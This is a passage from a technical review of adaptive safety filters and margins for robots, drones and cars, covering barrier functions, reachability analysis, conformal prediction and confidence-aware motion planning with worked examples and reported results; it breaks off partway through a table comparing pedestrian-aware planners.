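Because φ uses the largest ratio, a single calibration case can cause such a jump. The case that set the new ratio for distance had a score more than 4σ from the mean. If it was one of the anomalously low scores that Yun and Azizan describe, the score was between about 0.7 and 1.4, compared with a mean of 4.3. Its distance error was then only 6 to 12 cm, yet this one case made the car too cautious to finish most of its runs.

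The car didn't collide at any of these widths, so the safety result didn't depend on removing the outliers. But Yun and Azizan didn't test any width below 1σ, and collisions must return at some point as the margin shrinks. They also tested the widths on the unfamiliar obstacles. An engineer with only familiar calibration data would have to choose a width without seeing those results.

### What a slack variable gives up

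If no action satisfies the barrier condition, the optimisation has no solution and the filter has no command to send. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often avoid this by adding a slack variable δ:

minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² + pδ² subject to c(x̂, u) − ε(L_F + L_κ + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −δ.

With slack, the problem now always has a solution, and the large penalty *p* limits how much slack the optimisation uses. Yun and Azizan used this version with p = 100 in their experiments. They also enforced limits on speed and turning rate, which their formal definition leaves out.

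With a margin of 12 m, the car needs to brake at 5.5 m/s² but can only reach 5 m/s². The relaxed filter brakes fully and sets the slack δ to 1 m/s. Since h may now fall at up to 0.5h + 1 m/s, it can drop as low as −2 m, or 2 m past the stopping point, if the slack stays at that level. In general, if κ(h) = kh and the slack never exceeds δ, the system can leave the safe set by up to δ/k. Braking fully is still the best the car can do, but the filter no longer guarantees safety. Because the optimisation no longer fails, there is also no longer a clear signal to hand over to the backup controller.

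The filter can use slack even when a permitted action exists. Suppose ε = 0, the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition by *s*, and the control limits don't interfere. The optimum then leaves

δ = s/(1 + 2p‖G‖²)

of the shortfall in place. For the race car's steering, ‖G‖ is about 1, so with p = 100 only 0.5% remains. Where the controls have little effect on *h*, say ‖G‖ = 0.05, the filter leaves two thirds of the shortfall uncorrected, because fixing it would require a large departure from the proposed action.

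### When the machine's response is uncertain

A filter can know the state exactly and still misjudge what an action will do, for example because the car is carrying a heavy load. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, use a Gaussian process to learn the gap between the rate of change of *h* that a simple model predicts and the rate that they measure. The process gives a mean correction μ and a standard deviation σ for each state and action, and the barrier condition becomes

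F̃(x) + G̃(x)u + μ(x, u) − bσ(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x)).

F̃ and G̃ come from the simple model, and *b* is the number of standard deviations in the margin. As in Dean and colleagues' condition, part of the margin grows with the size of the action, because the process's estimate of how strongly the controls act is uncertain.

Castañeda and colleagues derive the exact condition for pointwise feasibility, which means that a permitted action exists at the current moment. Let *w* be the corrected estimate of the control's effect on *h*, and σ_w its standard deviation. With one control, a permitted action is sure to exist if

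|w| > b·σ_w.

The data must therefore determine whether the control raises or lowers *h*, with a margin of *b* standard deviations. With several controls, it is enough for this to hold along one direction in the control space. If it holds along none, a permitted action exists only where a small action or no action is sufficient, and the geometry is the same ellipse as before.

This result again assumes unlimited control. For the braking car, w = 2 and the shortfall is 5 m/s. If b = 3, σ_w = 0.5 and nothing else is uncertain, the filter counts only 0.5 m/s for each m/s² of braking. A permitted action exists in theory, but it requires braking at 10 m/s², which the car may not be able to do.

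The choice of *b* matters a great deal. The theorem that Castañeda and colleagues cite sets it to

b = √(2η² + 300·I·ln³((N+1)/δ)),

where η bounds the norm of the unknown function, I measures how much N + 1 measurements can reveal about it, and δ is here the permitted failure probability. With N = 189 and δ = 0.05, this exceeds 400 even if I is only 1. The newer bound of Fiedler and colleagues gave factors below 5 in their tests with 50 measurements.

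Castañeda and colleagues simulated a cruise controller with a target speed of 24 m/s behind a car doing 14 m/s, with a required gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The simple model had half the car's true mass and rolling resistance. A filter based on that model alone broke the gap limit after about seven seconds. They used the data from this failure to initialize the Gaussian process, then ran further episodes, stopping each one if no permitted action remained. Every stop came before the car became unsafe. The region with permitted actions grew as data accumulated, and by the seventh episode, with 189 data points, the car completed the run safely.

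When no action is permitted, a simulator can stop the episode, but a real car moving at speed needs a backup. The controller's only slack variable is on the stability constraint, which steers the speed towards 24 m/s, so the controller gives up stability when it conflicts with safety.

### Margins that narrow as data accumulate

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) uses a neural network to learn the missing forces while the robot moves. The software retrains the network about twice a second and measures its recent errors ten times a second. Weighted conformal prediction, which gives recent errors more weight, turns those errors into a margin D. The filter runs at 100 Hz and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst force within D of the network's prediction. The software empties the calibration record after each retraining, so the margin always reflects the current network's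 errors on data it has not trained on.

In simulation, a robot tried to follow a circle that lay entirely inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to intervene constantly. An unknown force pulled the robot towards the obstacle's centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. The robot never entered the obstacle in ten trials with each force. With the alternating force, its average distance from the surface was 0.36 m, compared with 1.59 m when it used a robust filter that learned only a bound on the force. With an adaptive filter that used a simpler model of the force, the robot spent 42.5% of the time inside the obstacle, even after the filter was tuned.

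Pan and colleagues set the coverage target at only 60%, because a higher one made the robot too cautious at the start. Actual coverage for the networks that learned during the run was between 57% and 67%. As with the race car, the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the margin held. The theory guarantees safety with a probability of at least 60%, but if that applied separately to each of 100 steps per second, there would be almost no guarantee for a whole run.

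The true force is also unobservable, so the software estimates it from changes in velocity, and the guarantee depends on how good those estimates are. Pan and colleagues prove a second bound that avoids the approximation but assumes limits on how fast the forces and the motion can change. With this bound and the alternating force, the robot kept an average distance of 2.62 m, which is further than with the robust filter. Adaptation was therefore worthwhile only with the first bound, whose proof is weaker because it relies on the approximation.

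They also flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight through a 7.6 m/s wind from a row of fans. For these flights they raised the coverage target to 90%. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The table shows averages over five flights.

| Filter | Time inside the 1 m limit | Average distance beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learned force | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
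| Adaptive with a simpler force model | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |

The version that started learning after 500 samples, or about four seconds, went roughly 12 cm past the limit at its worst. Waiting for 2,400 samples reduced this to less than a centimetre. Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles, but the robust filter had the fewest violations.

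A margin can also start wide and shrink only when the evidence justifies it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a margin known to be safe and tests several smaller ones in the background. After each step, the software compares the observed *h* with the predicted one and updates a running score for each candidate. In the paper's example, a step multiplies a candidate's score by 1.05 if the candidate would have been wide enough and by 0.55 if it would have been too small. The filter may adopt the candidate once its score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the candidate would have been wide enough every time. Each step in which it would have been too small takes about 12 successful steps to offset.

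If a candidate margin's risk of being too small stays at 10% or more, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the software checks. This guarantee requires no calibration data or exchangeability, but the method must start from a margin that is always large enough and always leaves a permitted action. The braking car has no such margin when it is already too close. Because the score describes past steps, the method also needs a limit on how much the risk can rise later. If a car switches to a small margin on dry road and then reaches ice, that limit must cover the added risk from the ice.

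## Resizing reachable safe sets

If rain cuts a car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the safe set has to shrink, and tightening the barrier condition does not shrink it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from failures, can compute the safe set for any assumed size of disturbance. When the assumption changes, software can recompute the set or switch to one it computed earlier.

### A game against the disturbance

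The method models safety as a game between two players. The controller chooses the action *u* to avoid failure. The disturbance *w* represents whatever the model leaves out, such as wind or a slippery road, and is assumed to push the system towards failure. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance respond instantly to the controller's current action, but not to future ones. The safe set has to allow for this because real wind, though it doesn't respond to the controller, could happen to be the worst possible wind for the chosen actions.

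Let l(x) measure how far state *x* is from failure, with negative values for failures. The safety value V(x) is the lowest value that *l* ever reaches when both players do their best:

V(x) = inf_β sup_u inf_{t ≥ 0} l(ξ(t)).

Here ξ(t) is the state after time *t*, and β is the disturbance's strategy for responding to the controller. The safe set contains the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

For the car, *l* is the distance *d* to the obstacle. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and road conditions may reduce that by up to 2 m/s², then V = d − v²/6. At 40 m and 15 m/s, V is 2.5 m, which is how far short of the obstacle the car would stop in the worst case. On a road known to be dry, V would be 17.5 m.

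Most systems have no such formula, so software computes V on a grid of states. V has to satisfy

min{ l(x) − V(x), max_u min_w ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w) } = 0,

where *f* is the rate of change of the state. In other words, either the system is already as close to failure as it will get, or the best action can only just stop V from falling. Bansal and colleagues' main warning concerns the cost, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion.

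Fisac and colleagues turn V into a filter with a simple rule. While V(x) > 0, the learned controller may do anything. When V reaches zero, the safest policy takes over:

u*(x) = argmax_u min_w ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w).

The controller takes the action predicted to raise V fastest because the model behind V may be wrong, even though a gentler action would often be enough to keep V from falling below zero.

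### Where the disturbance bound has to hold

In their framework, a Gaussian process learns the disturbance from the difference between the drone's measured acceleration and the acceleration its model predicts. At each grid point, the assumed range is the predicted disturbance plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This range contains the true disturbance with 95% probability at any one state, but not across all states at once, and it is close to the two-σ shortcut that later failed often in tests of SafeOpt. The software then recomputes V with the new range.

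Fisac and colleagues prove that the range has to contain the true disturbance only on the edge of a set of states, not everywhere, as the usual safety proof requires. The set can be all states with V(x) ≥ α, for any level α ≥ 0. To leave this set, the system has to cross its edge, where V(x) = α. If the range contains the true disturbance at every state on that edge, the safest policy can always stop V from falling there, so the system stays inside even if the range is wrong everywhere else.

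Suppose a fan disturbs the air within 30 cm of the floor, and the drone's model doesn't account for it. V is never larger than the distance to the floor, so every state with V = 0.4 m is at least 40 cm up, above the disturbed air. The drone can therefore stay in the set V ≥ 0.4 m indefinitely, although the original safe set, V ≥ 0, may no longer be safe.

A car on a road that is icy throughout has no such refuge. If V is computed for braking of at least 3 m/s² but the ice allows only 1.5 m/s², V falls at half the car's speed under full braking, whatever its starting value.

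Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes. Fisac and colleagues use the measurements that arrive in the meantime to check whether the old V is still trustworthy. Their stronger check estimates the probability that the assumed range is right everywhere on at least one level between zero and the current V. If this probability falls to a chosen threshold, the safest policy takes over and drives V upwards. The method doesn't specify a particular level to retreat to. As V rises, more levels lie between it and zero, so it becomes more likely that at least one of them is valid. The learned controller resumes control once confidence recovers.

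This probability is hard to compute because existing numerical methods can handle only about 25 sample points at a time. The drones therefore flew with a weaker check, the probability λ(x) that the disturbance at the *current* state lies in the assumed range. It starts at 95%, then drops to 83% if new measurements shift the predicted disturbance by one standard deviation, and to 50% if they shift it to the edge of the range. These figures assume a fixed standard deviation, as the flight software did. With the weaker check, the theory guarantees only that the safest policy will keep V from falling at that moment, with a probability of at least λ.

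Unlike the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, λ depends on the values that the drone measures. A damaged propeller would therefore lower λ even over familiar ground. But if the process has many old measurements nearby, a few new ones will hardly change its prediction. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements count for less.

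### A drone above a fan

The experiments used small quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The safety model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. A separate controller kept the quadrotors level, and a motion-capture system measured their positions.

In the first experiment, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell. V allowed for a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. At the edge of the safe set, the safest policy commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. Control then switched rapidly between the two controllers. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns little while another controller is flying. After about 40 seconds the learned controller climbed away, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

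The second experiment shows why relaxing an envelope needs a check. After ten seconds of flight, the software fitted its first Gaussian process and took about two seconds to compute a new safe set. The fit used too little data, and the new set was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the assumed range, λ fell, and the safest policy repeatedly kept the drone away from the floor. A second fit, with 20 seconds of data, produced a set between the first two in size, and low confidence caused no further interventions. Without the check, the drone would have relied on the oversized set until the second fit replaced it.

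In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a V that allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², and switched on a fan after 45 seconds. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so the disturbance was strongest near the floor. With the check on λ, the drone stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, it hit the floor repeatedly. The comparison includes only one flight of each kind, and the fan's placement favoured the method because the disturbance weakened as the drone climbed to higher values of V.

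### Computing the sets in advance

The computation took only two seconds because the model had just two variables. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) do this computation before deployment, for a range of conditions. They treat anything that might change, such as a wind limit or the size of an obstacle, as an extra state variable β that stays constant. A neural network learns the value V(x; β), and during operation the software looks up the value for the current β.

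For the stopping car, the equivalent is *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *b* is the available braking. At *d* = 40 m and *v* = 15 m/s, the lookup gives 17.5 m for *b* = 5 m/s², 2.5 m for *b* = 3 m/s² and −35 m for *b* = 1.5 m/s².

The network needs no examples of correct values, because training samples states and parameters at random and penalises the network wherever its output violates the reachability equation. According to Borquez and colleagues, grid methods mostly stop at about six variables, whereas one of their networks handled 12 in a problem with three vehicles whose minimum separations could change. A network for three state variables and one parameter trained in 75 minutes, hardly longer than it would have taken with the parameter fixed.

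That network controlled a simulated vehicle trying to escape a pursuer. Partway through, an engine failure cut the vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, and the engine later recovered. The two vehicles narrowly missed each other when the software updated β, but collided when it kept using the value for a healthy engine.

The success depended partly on the engine recovering in time. When the engine failed, the vehicle was already in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision under the reduced turning rate, so the updated policy could only delay a collision. Because the method treats β as constant, the value for a healthy engine does not account for possible failure. A failure can therefore leave the vehicle already outside the new safe set, in which case recomputing the set instantly is of limited use.

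The parameter can also be an uncertainty signal. In another simulation, β was the robot's confidence that a person nearby was walking straight towards a known goal. The robot allowed for a wider range of walking directions when its confidence was low. When the person swerved around an obstacle missing from the robot's map, confidence dropped, the area the person might reach expanded, and the robot steered around that area. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same idea to two driving examples.

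Borquez and colleagues tested this only in simulation, and they give no formal guarantee that the network's values are correct. They also assume that the software has the correct β. If it uses 5 m/s² of braking when the car has only 3 m/s², it will look up a value of 17.5 m instead of 2.5 m.

### Uncertainty as a kind of failure

A robot arm pulling a block out of a tower has no short list of state variables and no simple equations of motion. Latent safety filters therefore compute V inside a world model, using the internal state *z* that the model extracts from camera images. A classifier trained on labelled failures supplies l(z), and reinforcement learning fits V to

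V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the model's prediction of the next state after action *a*, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that helps the learning converge. The disturbance has disappeared from the game. As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the value now reflects what the model expects on average, not the worst that could happen.

V can therefore be far too high where the model's predictions are wrong. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, deals with this by changing the definition of failure. Let U be the Jensen–Rényi divergence of the ensemble for the last step, θ its calibrated threshold and *c* a positive constant. UNISafe replaces l(z) with

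l̃(z, U) = min{ l(z), c(θ − U) }.

This is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or the step is too uncertain. V is then negative wherever every available course of action leads to one or the other.

During operation, the filter replaces the proposed action with a learned backup action if the predicted value of the next state is too low. The backup may be unreliable, so in an extended version the robot halts and waits for a person if even the backup action has a divergence above θ. In demonstrations with a Jenga tower, changing the target block's colour didn't cause a halt, but larger changes to the scene did.

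In the main simulated test, an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Seo and colleagues also tried a harder version, with different block sizes, weights and friction, and a second task controller that learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. The table compares UNISafe with a latent filter that avoids only known failures. The remaining trials ran out of time.

| Task controller and version | No filter: safe success / failure | Known failures only | UNISafe |
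|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 58% / 41% | 68% / 30% | 72% / 20% |
| Imitation, normal | 52% / 44% | 42% / 51% | 57% / 15% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard | 48% / 52% | 51% / 49% | 64% / 22% |
| Imitation, hard | 17% / 58% | 18% / 62% | 38% / 31% |

With the imitation controller, the filter for known failures did worse than no filter. Its backup actions probably took the arm into situations that the world model had predicted incorrectly. UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row, but it intervened far more often. In the first row, it overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter without uncertainty. With the imitation controller, about 30% of UNISafe's trials ran out of time.

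A softer alternative is to subtract the uncertainty from the reward when training the task controller, so that the robot learns to avoid uncertain actions. A controller trained this way failed in 63% of normal trials and 95% of hard ones. Adding UNISafe reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas the filter treats too much uncertainty as unacceptable regardless of the reward.

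Seo and colleagues trained the world model for a real robot arm on 720 recordings made with a Jenga tower. The arm successfully took a block in 480 of them, 90 ended in failure, and the other 150 were random movements without contact. They then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had each knocked the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures, even though that filter had a stricter threshold. The test provides little evidence about progress, because the replayed commands can't adapt to the filter's corrections and were leading to a collapse anyway.

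In a driving simulation by Seo and colleagues, accounting for uncertainty helped less as the training data included more failures. The data combined 1,000 safe drives with a varying number of random drives, some of which entered the failure region. Without any random drives, the filter for known failures classified states with a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 50 random drives, the filters reached 84% and 93%, respectively, and with 500, both reached 97%.

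In the driving test with no recorded failures, raising the threshold θ by 0.3 cut the filter's detection rate for unsafe states from 95% to 43%.

### Moving the switching threshold

UNISafe's threshold stays fixed after calibration. Huriot and colleagues object that this can keep a robot out of safe but unfamiliar places. Their filter, ACoFi, learns V without an uncertainty signal and adjusts the switching threshold during operation based on how wrong V has recently been.

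Let Q(y, u) be the learned safety value of taking action *u* in internal state *y*. After the action, a new camera image gives the next state y′, and the software can compute what the value should have been:

R = (1 − γ) l(y) + γ min{ l(y), V(y′) }.

The difference between Q and R is the value-consistency residual. ACoFi records only overestimates, max(Q − R, 0), because underestimates don't threaten safety. Adaptive conformal inference turns this record into a margin *q*, and the filter accepts the task controller's next action only if

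Q(y, u) ≥ q + γr + (1 − γ) l(y),

where *r* is a small reserve. With γ = 0.98, r = 0.1 and l(y) = 5, the threshold is 0.2 when recent values have been accurate and *q* is zero. If overestimates push *q* up to 2, the threshold rises to 2.2. In the long run, the task controller's actions lead to a learned value below *r* in at most a fraction α of steps.

Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to steer past two obstacles to a goal. The training data had constant speed and exact steering, but in the hardest test both speed and steering varied at random by up to 100%. In that test, the learned value fell below the reserve in an average of 3.4 of about 600 steps per run with a fixed threshold, and 2.4 with ACoFi. Without the disturbances, the averages were 1.2 and 0. The car reached its goal all five times in every run, so the extra caution barely hindered it.

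CarGoal, a more difficult simulation, has a car with two driven wheels, fixed hazards, movable boxes and a camera view. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
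| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.1, ACoFi had about one seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold but reached fewer goals. The α = 0.4 setting is arguably more useful, since ACoFi then had less than a third of the fixed threshold's unsafe steps with no loss of progress. The filters differed little in goals reached, though, with each totaling 20 to 33 over the 25 runs. By contrast, the unfiltered car reached more than four times as many goals as any filtered one.

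In this table, a step counts as unsafe when the learned V is too low, whether or not the car hit anything. V therefore determines both when ACoFi switches and whether the result counts as safe. If the network assigns a high value to a state right beside a box, ACoFi lets the car continue and the step counts as safe. The simulator measures the distance to each obstacle, so Huriot and colleagues could have counted collisions, but they don't report a count. The experiment shows that ACoFi keeps the car in states where V is high. Although the filter was meant to avoid assuming that V is accurate, how much it reduces collisions still depends on that accuracy.

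### Letting the safe set grow

ACoFi can relax its threshold when V proves consistent, but V itself never improves. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, present Dyna-SAuR, a method that enlarges the permitted region as a robot gathers data. It trains an ensemble to predict the robot's motion and calls the model sufficiently certain about a state and action when

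H(ŝ′) ≤ λ₁.

Here H(ŝ′) is the part of the predicted next state's entropy that comes from a lack of knowledge, and λ₁ is a fixed threshold. A safety filter then learns to avoid both failures and uncertain predictions, entirely inside the model.

The filter earns a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and sufficiently certain. Otherwise the episode ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), as large as the most that the filter could ever earn. Its learned value Q therefore gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps before the system leaves the permitted region:

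E[T] ≥ log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2).

With γ = 0.99, for example, the highest possible value is 100, and a value of 90 implies an expected 298 steps or more.

As with a barrier condition, a flat boundary separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. Here a network sets the boundary by outputting a vector for each state. The vector's direction sets the direction of the boundary, and its length, between 0 and 1, sets how much the filter forbids. For a single motor with commands from −1 to 1, a length of 0.25 forbids a quarter of the range. Training penalises long vectors to keep the filter from forbidding more than necessary. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still prevented failures, but the robot performed its task worse.

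Once the filter passes an evaluation, the task controller trains with the filter active and collects new data. The software retrains the ensemble on the larger dataset, which brings more states and actions below the entropy threshold, so the next filter can allow more of them. The envelope therefore changes only between training rounds.

The first test was a cart that had to balance a pole and reach a goal at the limit of its permitted range, far from the initial data. The certain region grew until the cart could get there. In ten repetitions, training caused at most one failure each, at least a hundred times fewer than with any of the three methods in the comparison. (The count leaves out the collection of the initial data.)

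Dyna-SAuR also cut failures at least a hundredfold on a simulated two-legged walker, whose state has 17 dimensions. The certain region grew less, and performance levelled off after a good start. It matched an established safe learning method but fell short of a similar method with no filter. Eisele and colleagues name slow growth in high dimensions as a limitation. Growth is probably slow because the filter keeps the robot away from uncertain states, so the region can expand only where data near its edge also reduce the uncertainty just beyond it, and 17 dimensions give it far more directions in which to expand.

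Enlarging the safe set is safe only if low uncertainty means accurate predictions. The drone's first Gaussian process violated this condition after ten seconds of flight, and new measurements revealed the error before the drone hit the floor. A filter trained inside an overconfident model needs a similar check against the robot's observations.

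## Widening safety margins in motion planning

A motion planner chooses a path several seconds ahead, so it can steer around an uncertain region long before a safety filter, which checks one action at a time, would have to brake. Many planners use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the planner finds the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first one, and replans from the new state.

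Uncertainty usually enters as a constraint on each planned position. Let p(τ) be the robot's planned position τ steps ahead, ŷ(τ) the predicted position of a pedestrian, r the smallest acceptable distance, and C(τ) the error margin for that step. The planner requires

‖p(τ) − ŷ(τ)‖ ≥ r + C(τ).

Each person has a circular keep-out region that usually grows with τ, because predictions further ahead are less accurate. The planner can go around the region or arrive later, so a wider margin often slows the robot. *HMPO* (2020) similarly encloses the limbs of a person working beside a robot in capsules, and adjusts the capsules' radius according to how well the camera can see the joints. Entering a capsule only adds a penalty to the planner's objective, so the robot may still enter one if every alternative scores worse.

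### Confidence in a model of people

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, consider a small drone that crosses a room where a person is walking. The drone's software assumes that the person is heading for a known goal *g* and prefers short routes. It scores each possible step *u* from position *x* by the distance the person would then walk in total, with a minus sign:

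Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖.

The predicted probability of a step is

P(u | x; β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all possible steps u′. If β is large, the person almost always takes the shortest route. If β is zero, every step is equally likely. Cognitive scientists usually read β as a measure of how rational someone is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model fits. The software keeps a belief b(β) over about ten values and updates it after each observed step:

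b(β) ← P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′).

It also evens out the belief slightly between updates, so that older steps count for less.

Suppose a person 10 m from the goal can step 1 m towards it, away from it, left or right, and β is either 10 or 0.05. A step to the left is about 9,000 times as likely if β is 0.05 as if it is 10. A step towards the goal is only 3.8 times as likely if β is 10, so it takes about seven of them to offset one step to the side. Confidence can therefore fall quickly and recover gradually, which is safer than the reverse. As confidence falls, the region where the person might soon be grows.

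The planner by Fisac and colleagues rejects any position where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It judges a whole path by its riskiest moment, which they acknowledge is optimistic, since ten moments at 0.9% could add up to 9%. They rely on frequent replanning to correct this.

Another weakness of a probability threshold is that lower confidence widens the keep-out region only up to a point. The drone counts as colliding if it is inside a 0.3 m square around the person, and the room is 3.66 m square. If the prediction spreads evenly over the whole room, the probability of a collision at any given place is only 0.67% (ignoring the drone's own tracking error). The planner could then send the drone anywhere, including straight at the person.

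The experiments replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people around a simulated drone, and compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to the known goal, all three versions performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone that inferred β kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept a similar distance to the other versions but arrived several seconds sooner.

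In the coffee-spill test, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 should have been the most cautious, but it also came closer to people than the drone that inferred β. The weak 1% threshold may partly explain this. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) is about speeding up this kind of inference.

### Following distance and speed

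*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the same idea to other vehicles. Its software compares those vehicles' recent accelerations with the predicted ones, and predicts a wider range of accelerations when the two have matched poorly.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter for following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the one behind needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car in front brakes at *b*, the required gap is

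0.5v + v²/(2 × 5) − v²/(2b).

The required gap is 12.5 m if the software predicts with high confidence that *b* will not exceed 5 m/s², and 35.9 m if *b* could be as high as 8 m/s². In the latter case, if the actual gap is 20 m, the second car would have to slow to 21.9 m/s.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* describes a case in which a car is approaching an intersection at 21 m/s with the right of way when another driver pulls out past a stop line. The prediction network had predicted that the driver would wait, partly because the surrounding cars were waiting. Software that tracked confidence in the network's predictions detected the possible collision 47.8 m before the line. Without confidence tracking, the software detected it only 5.83 m before the line, and the car crashed despite maximum braking. At 5 m/s², a car needs 44.1 m to stop from 21 m/s,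 so even the earlier detection leaves less than 4 m to spare.

### Conformal margins around moving agents

The 1% threshold holds only if the model of people is right for some value of β. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) instead calibrate the margins C(τ) on recorded errors. To cover the whole task, they divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among its T steps. With δ = 5% and T = 30, each margin may fail with probability 1/600. For 1,500 calibration trajectories, the conformal rule then sets each margin to the second-largest error recorded at that step.

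The test used a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The planner looked five seconds ahead and replanned twice a second. The car came closer than the required distance in one of 100 runs, fewer than the five that δ would allow.

However, the experiment departed from the theory. Each run lasted 60 planning steps instead of 30, so by the same argument the failure probability for a whole run could be as high as 10%. Lindemann and colleagues also used the smallest of the margins they had computed for different starting times, and added slack variables. The generous margins probably explain the low number of violations better than the theorem does.

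Replanning made the method usable. When the planner had to commit to all 30 seconds of driving in advance, it found no solution because the margins for the later steps were too large. In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians, replanning reduced the average penalty for a path, which was mostly for speed, from 414 to 367.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the margins during operation with ACI, so they need no calibration data from before the flight. They keep a separate margin for each number of steps ahead and update it using older predictions whose outcomes are now known. They cap each margin at the largest error that the obstacle's physical limits allow, so that it cannot become infinite.

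In their test, a simulated drone had to dodge a frisbee, with a horizon of half a second and 1,000 throws per setting. With adaptive margins and a target miss rate of 2.5%, the planner had a feasible plan in 83.8% of runs, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. With margins from a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that assumes Gaussian errors, the figures were 97.1% and 100%. The adaptive margins let the drone pass 45% closer to the frisbee on average, which Dixit and colleagues count as an advantage. But over all throws, the drone had a feasible plan and avoided the frisbee about 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the Kalman filter.

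Dixit and colleagues attribute the missing plans to the margin jumping suddenly when the step size is too large. A margin can be the right size at each moment and still grow too fast for the drone to get out of the way. Their safety theorem assumes this never happens, a property called recursive feasibility. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same adaptive regions to block unsafe actions while a robot plans with incomplete information about its surroundings.

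### Adjusting the decision directly

A margin that covers everyone's movements can make a robot stop because of a bad prediction about someone on the far side of a square. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by leaving out the margin and adjusting a setting λ of the planner from the losses that its decisions cause:

λ ← λ + η(ε − loss).

A higher λ means bolder decisions, ε is the target for the average loss, and η is the step size. In one example, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, λ is the belt's speed, and the loss is the share of failed grasps. The failure rate is proportional to the speed and reaches 20% at full speed, so the right setting for a 5% target is a quarter of full speed. The controller kept average failures within the target over 1,000 simulations without being given the relationship between speed and failures.

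The average loss after *t* steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

where λ₁ is the starting value. This requires a setting λ_safe that is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps, whatever the others do. As with cost-aware ACI, no such setting may exist in an emergency. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) adopts the same condition for groups of robots and combines the method with control barrier functions.

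Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a busy square, using video of real pedestrians. Here λ is the weight the planner puts on staying away from people. It rises when the nearest person is less than 2 m away and falls otherwise.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
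| Fixed, very cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |
| ACI margins, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes, each time |
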